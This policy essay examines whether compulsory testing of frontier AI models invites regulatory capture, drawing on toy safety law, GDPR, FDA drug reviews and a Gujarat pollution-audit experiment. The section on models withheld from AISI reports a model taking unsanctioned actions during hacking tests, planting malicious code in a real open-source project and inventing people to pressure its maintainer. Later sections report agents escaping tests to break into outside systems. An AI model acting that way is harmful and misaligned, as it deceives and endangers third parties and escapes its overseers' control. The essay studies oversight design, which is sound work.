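The United States has no compulsory testing of frontier models, so other industries provide better evidence of who gains from such rules. In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price had imported up to about two million toys that broke the limit on lead in paint, and they paid a $2.3 million penalty in 2009. Congress responded to the recalls with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required outside laboratories to test children's products.

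The law burdened small toymakers more because they spread the cost of each test over fewer toys. Testing one toy could cost from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. If a test cost $1,000, a workshop that made 500 copies would pay $2 per toy, while a factory that made 500,000 would pay a fifth of a cent.

Mattel, which had sold $5.9 billion worth of toys in 2008, gained a further advantage. The Associated Press reported in August 2009 that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had approved the company's request to test toys in its own laboratories. The law allowed this if the commission found that a company's laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an outside one and was safe from undue influence by its owner. Staff also had to be able to report pressure to the commission in confidence. Mattel, one of the companies behind the recalls, could therefore meet the new law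 by using its own laboratories, which few small toymakers could afford to set up.

Mattel's case looks more like the critics' forecast for AI than anything in the FRONTIER Act does. But Mattel still had to test its toys, and its use of the exemption does not show that the tests were too strict. Parents had good reason to want less lead in toys, even if the rules helped the largest toymaker.

Politicians eventually listened to the smaller firms. The commission postponed many of the testing requirements, and in 2011 Congress gave relief to businesses that took in no more than $1 million a year from consumer products, for items they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer. Those businesses still needed outside tests for some serious hazards, including lead in paint. The relief came three years after the law, which might have been too late for some workshops. A three-year wait could hurt an AI start-up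 even more, since its first model would be long out of date.

### Market concentration after the EU's data protection law

Better measurements exist for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. It restricted how companies could use personal data and applied to small firms as well as large ones. To study its effects, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023).

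In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers than the smaller ones, and market concentration rose by 17% on a standard measure, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. For comparison, this measure would rise by 25% if one of five equal firms disappeared and the other four split its customers equally.

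The increase is good evidence that a rule can favour large firms even when its purpose has nothing to do with them. A website owner worried about fines may prefer a supplier with a large legal department, whether or not that supplier treats data better. Hospitals and banks could choose AI models the same way, even if a testing law exempted small developers.

A larger share of a smaller market can still mean fewer contracts. Suppose a supplier had 20 of 100 contracts before the law, and the total then fell by 15% to 85. It would need more than 23.5% of the remaining contracts to have more than it started with. The study measured which suppliers websites used, not the suppliers' profits, so it can't establish that Google or Facebook made more money.

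Most of the overall effect had also faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the law while the EU was drafting it. Benefiting from a rule is therefore poor evidence that a firm wanted it.

### Why a profitable rule can still be a good one

Suppose a testing law prevents an average of $300 million a year in damage from cyberattacks. It costs $60 million a year to run and comply with, and weaker competition costs customers another $40 million. The law would not be an example of capture even if one leading developer made an extra $20 million, because the public would be $200 million better off each year.

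The leading developer might profit because the law is working as intended. If a competitor's model fails because it helps people make biological weapons, customers will move to models that passed. The accounts would look the same if the competitor had lost those sales because of a pointless test.

A rule can also be bad even if leading firms lose money from it. If a six-month test found nothing that a two-week test would have missed, every developer would lose sales and the public would wait longer for useful models. OpenAI's complaint about delay would then be correct, whatever its motive.

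The more useful comparison is between the proposed law and an alternative that protects people equally well with less harm to competition. If a leading developer opposed a small-firm exemption that created no extra danger, or insisted on a method that only its own laboratory could use, it would be asking for limits on competition that the public didn't need. Anthropic's framework exempts most start-ups, which counts against suspecting Anthropic of this.

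## Is capture likelier under compulsion or under voluntary agreements?

Compulsory testing would end testers' fear of losing access, but it could also give developers more to gain from influencing the testers. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these two effects compare.

### A bargaining calculation

Suppose a developer thinks voluntary testing is worth $10 million per model, because it gets expert advice and can tell customers that a government examined the product. A report of a serious problem would cost it $40 million in lost sales. If V is the value of being tested, L the loss from a bad report and p the chance of one, the developer stays in the scheme only while

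p × L ≤ V

With these figures, it stays while the chance of a bad report is at most 25%.

Now suppose that honest testers would report a serious problem in 40% of models. The developer would expect to lose $16 million and gain $10 million per model, so it would leave. To keep their access, the testers would have to soften or drop 15 of the 40 bad reports they would otherwise write for every 100 models.

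A law that requires access removes this limit, and the testers can publish all 40 reports. The developer would still prefer fewer, and cutting the chance of a bad report from 40% to 30% would save it $4 million on average. If the testers could also delay the model's release, a bad report might cost $400 million, and the same reduction would save $40 million. A $10 million lobbying campaign that achieved this reduction would lose the developer $6 million if the testers could only publish, but gain it $30 million if they could also delay release.

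| Arrangement | Can the developer withdraw? | Highest chance of a bad report it will accept | Value to it of cutting that chance by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Yes | 25% | $4 million |
| Compulsory access only | No | No limit | $4 million |
| Compulsory access and power to delay release | No | No limit | $40 million |

Compulsion therefore removes one route to influence, but a power to delay gives developers more reason to use others, such as lobbying over who runs the testing body. On these numbers, fear of losing access lowers the chance of a bad report from voluntary testers by 15 points. Testers with a power to delay would be more lenient than voluntary ones only if developers cut that chance by more than 15 points in other ways. Whether developers could do so depends on how well the body is protected from their influence.

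When testers can delay a model's release, a developer also has a reason to want its rivals treated harshly. Voluntary testing offers little opportunity for entry-barrier capture, because the testers cannot keep any model off the market.

Compulsory access without any power over release looks the least vulnerable of the three, though it has two weaknesses. It gives developers that would have left a voluntary scheme a reason to influence the testing, because they have to stay. The penalty for refusing access also has to exceed what a developer would lose from honest testing. In the example, honest testing leaves the developer $6 million worse off, so it would rather pay a $5 million fine than hand over the model.

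The value to a developer of being tested can change too. If refusing would cost the developer $6 million in bad publicity, it would accept honest testing even without a law. Pressure from another government could lower that value, and this is probably part of what happened to AISI in September 2026.

### The models withheld from AISI

On 4 August 2026 AISI published a report that embarrassed two developers and AISI itself. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during AISI's hacking tests, and some of these actions affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In the worst case it tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer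 refused, and AISI knew of no harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, its normal practice at the time, and had switched off their cyber safeguards.

Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that an institute that relies on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and called for compulsory tests.

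Anthropic never publicly gave a reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to AISI. In its launch announcement, it said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The order of events suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI. The bargaining calculation predicts similar behaviour, since a developer that receives a bad report should expect more of them.

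Some of the evidence counts against retaliation. AISI's August report also named an OpenAI model, yet OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But OpenAI had less to resent, since its model accounted for only two of the 19 actions. Anthropic also had some reason to expect a better report the second time. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic published those figures itself, even though a 30% rate still reflects poorly on the model.

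Anthropic may simply have been worried about containment. Ticong reports that the company paused some outside hacking tests in August and tightened its controls. A company could reasonably hesitate to give a stronger model to testers whose last experiment had reached the public internet. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

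The best-supported explanation, however, is pressure from Washington. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

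That policy could explain why AISI was able to test Astra, if American officials had already finished with it. It fits less easily with Mythos 5, which AISI was allowed to test even though the US government had also restricted it. If the request reached Anthropic only after 1 September, the company withheld Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative and the White House later made the practice general.

Anthropic may have had little choice even before any formal request. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's sources as saying that the administration had taken over decisions about who received the two companies' restricted models. The White House said participation was voluntary, but those sources disputed that.

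On 22 September the companies launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and AISI reportedly could not test those before release either. The White House then reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that Britain had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe fits the period between the two newspaper reports, but by then AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks.

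The reversal is further evidence that the decision was largely the US government's. If Anthropic had been punishing AISI, it might have continued after the White House changed its mind. The episode is therefore an imperfect example of a firm punishing a tester, though nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that the company welcomed the excuse.

AISI's behaviour afterwards shows no obvious sign of intimidation. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reversal, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which examined how Mythos 5's failure to respect limits had contributed to the attack. But Anthropic had already accepted that the model was partly at fault and published a parallel analysis the same day, so AISI did not have to contradict the company.

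The case does show a dependence that the usual argument for compulsion overlooks. If the developer in the example values pleasing the White House at more than $10 million, it will abandon even a tester that never writes a bad report. AISI could not have protected its access by being lenient.

A British testing law might have helped with access to some of the models. If it had covered every frontier model on sale in Britain, Anthropic would have had to either delay Opus 5.5 there or disregard the White House. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so such a law might not have covered it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thinks access will get worse whatever Britain does, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".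 The October reversal somewhat weakens his forecast.

### Voluntary testing with an informal veto

The US government can also delay American developers' models without a law, as the White House did with GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to employees that the company had told the government a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the government restricted Anthropic's models earlier that month.

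In the example, a developer that stood to lose $400 million would stay in a voluntary scheme only if the chance of a bad report was 2.5% or less. OpenAI stayed, presumably because refusing the White House would also have hurt it, as Anthropic had just discovered. An arrangement like this gives developers the larger reward for influencing officials and gives testers no secure right of access. It may be more vulnerable to capture than a law with a published standard, even if the law included a power to delay.

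### How the EU has used its powers

The EU's AI Office has been able to compel access since 2 August 2026, so it should provide the first real evidence about compulsion. Its most visible case concerns the AI agents that escaped tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU.

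Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So the Commission has asked for information but has not used its power to demand a model.

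Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission is being lenient. Officials have to establish what happened before they can accuse anyone, and the companies could challenge a hasty decision in court. The Commission started from incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. It would be a stronger sign of independence if the AI Office found a problem that a developer had not disclosed.

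The investigations may depend on the AI Act's research exemption. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and some legal experts doubt that the Act covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Both readings seem arguable. If the Commission accepted the companies' reading that the exemption applies, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the decision was an honest legal judgement or a favour, unless officials published their reasoning.

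The possible fine gives the companies a strong reason to press their view. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, so it could justify spending up to $30 million on legal arguments that cut the chance of that fine by ten percentage points. Legal argument is a legitimate way to influence a regulator, but a campaign group that wants a broader reading of the Act has far less to spend on it.

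European testers have also had difficulty obtaining the newest models. In September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not get Mythos 5.1, The Next Web reported. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and does not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. At least the Office's new powers did not stop Anthropic from cooperating with another EU body. The companies' response to a compulsory request for a model would be better evidence of whether they keep cooperating under compulsion.

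### Fees and deadlines in American drug reviews

Drug regulation in the United States shows what happens to bargaining when a firm cannot refuse a test. For decades, companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug there. Because the FDA can block a drug entirely, it is the closest older equivalent to a testing body with power over the release of AI models.

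The companies could still bargain collectively over money and time. By the late 1980s, patients with AIDS were complaining about the FDA's slow reviews as loudly as the industry was. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to review their drugs and the FDA commits to deadlines for most of its decisions. The FDA now generally aims to decide within ten months on an ordinary new drug and within six on one that promises a major improvement. The fees supply roughly two-thirds of the money for the FDA's human drugs programme.

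A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so it cannot withhold the money to punish a rejection. But the law authorizing these fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates new targets with industry. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose a large part of its review staff. Drug companies as a group therefore have some influence over how fast the FDA works, even though no single company can threaten to leave.

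The deadlines did speed up reviews. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the deadlines also changed when officials made decisions, with approvals bunching together in the weeks before a deadline.

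Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high, and their odds of receiving the FDA's most serious warning were about 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

FDA staff disputed some of the study's data and its conclusion. In a 2012 paper, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that the rush cut short the last stage of discussion. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline.

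Faster approval also helped patients. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. By those estimates, the law was good for the public even if the deadlines caused some bad approvals.

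The deadlines would not count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress had public reasons for them and the benefits may well have outweighed the harm. But they show that a regulator with a full veto can become more lenient just because it is short of time. AI testers could face worse time pressure, because a model may be out of date within the ten months the FDA has to review an ordinary drug.

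### When testers miss a deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would give CAISI a deadline too. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but it could not block the models' release. Developers would publish the findings and their own response. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

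The Institute for Security and Technology considers this the weakest part of the plan. It argues that the requirement would bind least when CAISI was busiest, because releases would be permitted automatically if the regulator was overloaded. The Institute accepts that there is good reason to avoid putting a government censor between a company and the public, but notes that publishing a warning does not stop a dangerous release and that liability after a catastrophe comes too late.

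When the FDA misses a review deadline today, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. OpenAI's rule is closer to the American drug law of 1938, under which a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, which was already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the company had to resubmit it, which restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the following year Congress ended automatic approval. CAISI would have less power than Kelsey had, because it could not refuse a model.

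The bargaining calculation shows how a company could benefit from such a rule without changing any report. Suppose again that honest testers would report a serious problem in 40% of models. If they finish only three-quarters of their evaluations on time, the chance of a bad report before launch falls to 30%. That reduction is worth $4 million per model to the developer, as much as persuading the testers to drop a quarter of their bad reports. If the testers could also delay a release when they found a problem, but lost that power at the deadline, the same shortfall in finished evaluations would be worth $40 million.

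A developer could help cause this by answering questions slowly or lobbying against CAISI's budget. It could also happen by accident. Kelly reported that Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September. Nothing suggests that they meant to overload anyone, but a small testing body with a fixed deadline would have had to examine all three at once.

The institute suggests giving testers either enough money to meet the deadline or a time-limited extension when they miss it. An extension would reverse the developer's incentive by making a missed deadline costly. If an extension cost the developer $20 million in delayed sales, a 25% chance of one would mean an expected loss of $5 million, and the developer would still face the full test. It would therefore have good reason to answer questions promptly and to support a larger budget for CAISI.

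An extension would also let officials impose a short delay, which would bring back some of the larger stakes. Officials could use it to hold up a company they disliked, and a developer might lobby for its rivals to wait longer. Capping the length of extensions would limit both risks, but Congress would still have to decide what happens if the testers haven't finished by then.

OpenAI's blueprint has one safeguard against routine overload, since it would not make evaluations compulsory until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. But that condition would give developers who wanted to avoid compulsory testing a reason to keep CAISI small. In the autumn of 2026, CAISI was far from meeting the condition.

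## Which safeguards against capture have worked

A testing body can be useful even if companies have some influence over it. Carpenter and Moss think weak capture may affect most regulation, but argue that good design can keep it weak. Many people have proposed such designs for AI, but the best evidence that such a design works comes from pollution audits in India.

### A seat for public-interest groups

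Regulators often do better by cooperating with companies, which then volunteer information and fix problems without a court case, but years of friendly dealings also make capture easier. Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, began their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* with this dilemma.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator saw, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to take a company to court. If officials let a company off in return for favours, the group would know and could bring the case itself. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to capture the group too, so they wanted several groups to compete for the role.

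In AI testing, this could help most with the choice of harms to test for. The lawyer for benefit claimants in the earlier example would no longer need officials to find her idea interesting, because she would be present when they set the budget. Access to everything is harder to arrange because reports on unreleased models can contain working attacks. The group's staff would need security clearance, and the government would decide who got it. Some AI safety groups also have donors who invest in developers.

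The evidence for this safeguard is modest. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz examined programmes that give consumers a voice in American insurance regulation and concluded that they can limit capture if well designed. But he relied on case studies, which cannot show what regulators would have done without the programmes.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly outside audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that often cost around 40,000 to do properly,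 which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and kept the other 240 on the old one.

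The new system made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
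- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

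Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at factories under the new system than under the old one. Better incentives therefore made existing auditors more honest, which is encouraging for AI testing, where replacing them would be difficult.

Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is less certain because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Limiting their influence lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator often threatened to close such factories or cut off their electricity.

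Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. They argue that the changes depended on each other. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

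### What AI testers could copy

The experiment involved private auditors who depended on the companies they judged, so it is most relevant to private AI auditors. AISI and CAISI staff already draw government salaries, and developers do not choose the officials who test their models.

Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest change to copy. The government could collect a levy from the five developers that have agreements with CAISI and use it to pay auditors at a fixed rate.

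Random assignment would help, but less than it did in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms were available. If only three organisations can test frontier models, a lottery stops a developer from choosing the most lenient, but each auditor can expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. The developer could also offer jobs to the auditor's staff, a problem that cooling-off rules address better than lotteries do. Auditors need time to learn a company's systems. For complicated work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

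Repeat checks would have to cover a larger share of AI evaluations than of factory visits in Gujarat. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 factories and visit each three times a year. Checking 20% of those 45 visits would mean nine checks, which would almost certainly catch a team that routinely made up readings. If three AI auditors shared 20 evaluations a year, checking 20% would mean four repeats in total, and an auditor that softened one important report would have an 80% chance of escaping a check. With so few evaluations, a public testing body could repeat half or even all of them.

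AI models are easier to retest than factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for the second test. That test would depend on the developer providing the copy, so the law should require it.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest of these safeguards to apply to AI testing. Two people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams that attack the same model may honestly find different weaknesses. Paying them to agree would encourage both to run the same predictable tests. It would make more sense to reduce an auditor's pay when someone later finds a serious weakness that a competent test should have caught.

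Gujarat's regulator could also punish the factories that honest audits exposed. AISI and CAISI have no such power, so more accurate reports might change developers' behaviour less.

### Licensed private auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would have private auditors do much of the checking. According to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by CAISI. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, then report to CAISI. CAISI could revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

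The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued, in answers to questions about the draft, that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Sexton also thought private auditors might be better protected from the White House, although the Commerce Department would still control their licences. Government testers, however, do not need developers' fees and can more easily use classified information.

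Under the draft, each developer would hire its own IVO, which is a serious weakness. Gujarat's old system worked the same way, and its certificates and penalties did not stop auditors from lying. An IVO might behave better because it would have a more valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues note that even in American markets with a few large, well-known auditors, reputation has not always kept reports reliable.

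The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, adds some useful protections. Under the U.S. House text, an IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a finding removed before officials saw it. The report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access. The government could also order another assessment to check the findings, but these checks would not be random, and the bill does not require a different IVO to do them. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

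The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. Few organisations might take the work without this protection, but it removes one penalty for careless auditing. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks "truly independent verification". OpenAI supports the bill's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI may expect lenient audits or just prefer one national system.

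Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are still largely untested. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, which promotes the idea, mentions bills, studies and pilots in several states. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in Congress over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

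### Would many private regulators be harder to capture?

Some supporters of private oversight think several competing regulators would be harder to capture than a single agency, because a company would have to influence all of them and the government could replace any that were captured. The argument is convincing only if companies cannot choose their regulator. If they can, a company needs to find only one lenient regulator.

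*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to spend money on good methods for detecting unsafe behaviour. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop their models safely or cut corners to get ahead.

In a model by Bova and colleagues, paying regulators only when they catch an unsafe company can backfire. If good regulators deter companies from behaving unsafely, they earn nothing because there is nobody to catch. They then stop spending on good methods, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

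A simplified calculation shows what the second scheme requires. Let g be the government's payment, let good methods cost 1, and let q be the share of missed dangers that the government later discovers. Suppose companies behave safely under a careful regulator and unsafely under a careless one. The careful regulator earns g − 1, and the careless one earns g(1 − q) on average. Being careful pays better only if

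q × g > 1

If the payment is 3, the government has to discover more than a third of the dangers that careless regulators miss. If it discovers only a tenth, the payment has to be more than 10. Governments would therefore still need public testers to find what private regulators miss. Bova and colleagues also conclude that governments would need a strong capacity to monitor AI.

In one model, a market of private regulators balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does. The result is weaker evidence about capture, because the model matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose a lenient one, and it leaves out lobbying and job offers. It also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, while frontier AI has about five developers and few qualified testers.

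Ball proposes a voluntary version in which developers that accept oversight from an approved private body gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If that protection were worth $10 million per model, it would raise the developer's gain from taking part to $20 million in the previous section's bargaining calculation. The developer would lose $16 million on average from honest reports, so it would stay. But if it could choose among several overseers, it would still do better with a lenient one.

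### Safeguards for public testers

Most safeguards that close one route of influence open another.

| Safeguard | Influence it limits | Influence it may open | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest groups with formal rights | Private deals between officials and companies | Companies may fund or befriend the groups | Case studies in other fields |
| Two public bodies testing the same model | Leniency by one body | Companies may favour the milder body | Bank examinations; not measured in AI |
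| Licensed auditors hired by developers | Political control of testing | Auditors may compete to be lenient | Similar system failed in Gujarat |
| Auditors assigned by lot, paid centrally and checked | Paying for a good report | Job offers to auditors | Worked in Gujarat for two years; untested in AI |
| Fixed public funding | Lobbying over the yearly budget | Whoever runs the body may refuse to spend | Mixed results in financial regulation |
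| Duty to publish | Burying bad results | Softer wording and grades | Mixed results in other fields |
| Outside review of dropped findings | Quiet deletions | Testers may leave findings out of drafts | Proposed only |

Two public testers can expose each other's mistakes, but the arrangement works badly if companies can choose between them. In 2007 Countrywide Financial, a huge American mortgage lender, switched to a new main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the firms it oversaw. Congress abolished that regulator after the financial crisis. Taking turns can also weaken oversight. American bank supervision became more lenient when state and federal examiners began alternating visits instead of both visiting in every period. AISI and CAISI should therefore test the same models independently rather than divide the models between them.

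Fixed funding would make it harder for developers to keep a testing body small by lobbying over its budget each year. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau this protection by funding it from the Federal Reserve's earnings. But in February 2025 its acting director, chosen by President Trump, declined to request any money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. The draft Great American AI Act would protect CAISI less, since it would authorise $100 million a year only for 2027 to 2029, and Congress would still have to provide the money. CAISI could also collect fees from developers and IVOs.

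A duty to publish can expose what private auditors find, as well as prevent a halt like the one at CAISI in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 30 days to publish a summary of each IVO report and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. The attorney general and any state attorneys general who had chosen to receive the reports could ask the Commerce Department to review redactions that seemed too broad. Members of the public could not request a review or use freedom of information law to obtain the full report.

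Publishing grades can also put pressure on inspectors to inflate them. In a 2012 study of restaurant hygiene ratings, the law professor Daniel Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so customers learned little from the published grades. A testing body that had to publish everything might similarly start calling most weaknesses "moderate". Publishing the raw scores alongside the grades would make this easier to notice.

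Outside review could show whether findings were dropped or softened before publication. Testers would send their first draft to a reviewer with security clearance before the developer saw it. The reviewer would compare it with the final report, ask the reason for each such change, and publish the number left unexplained. METR has said that it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but readers have only METR's word for that.

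Testers who knew that a reviewer would see their first draft might discuss awkward findings with the developer by phone before writing anything down. Requiring testers to keep their original test logs would make this harder, because the reviewer could compare the draft with what the model did. The reviewer would need the technical skill to read those logs, and most people with that skill have worked for a developer or a testing body.
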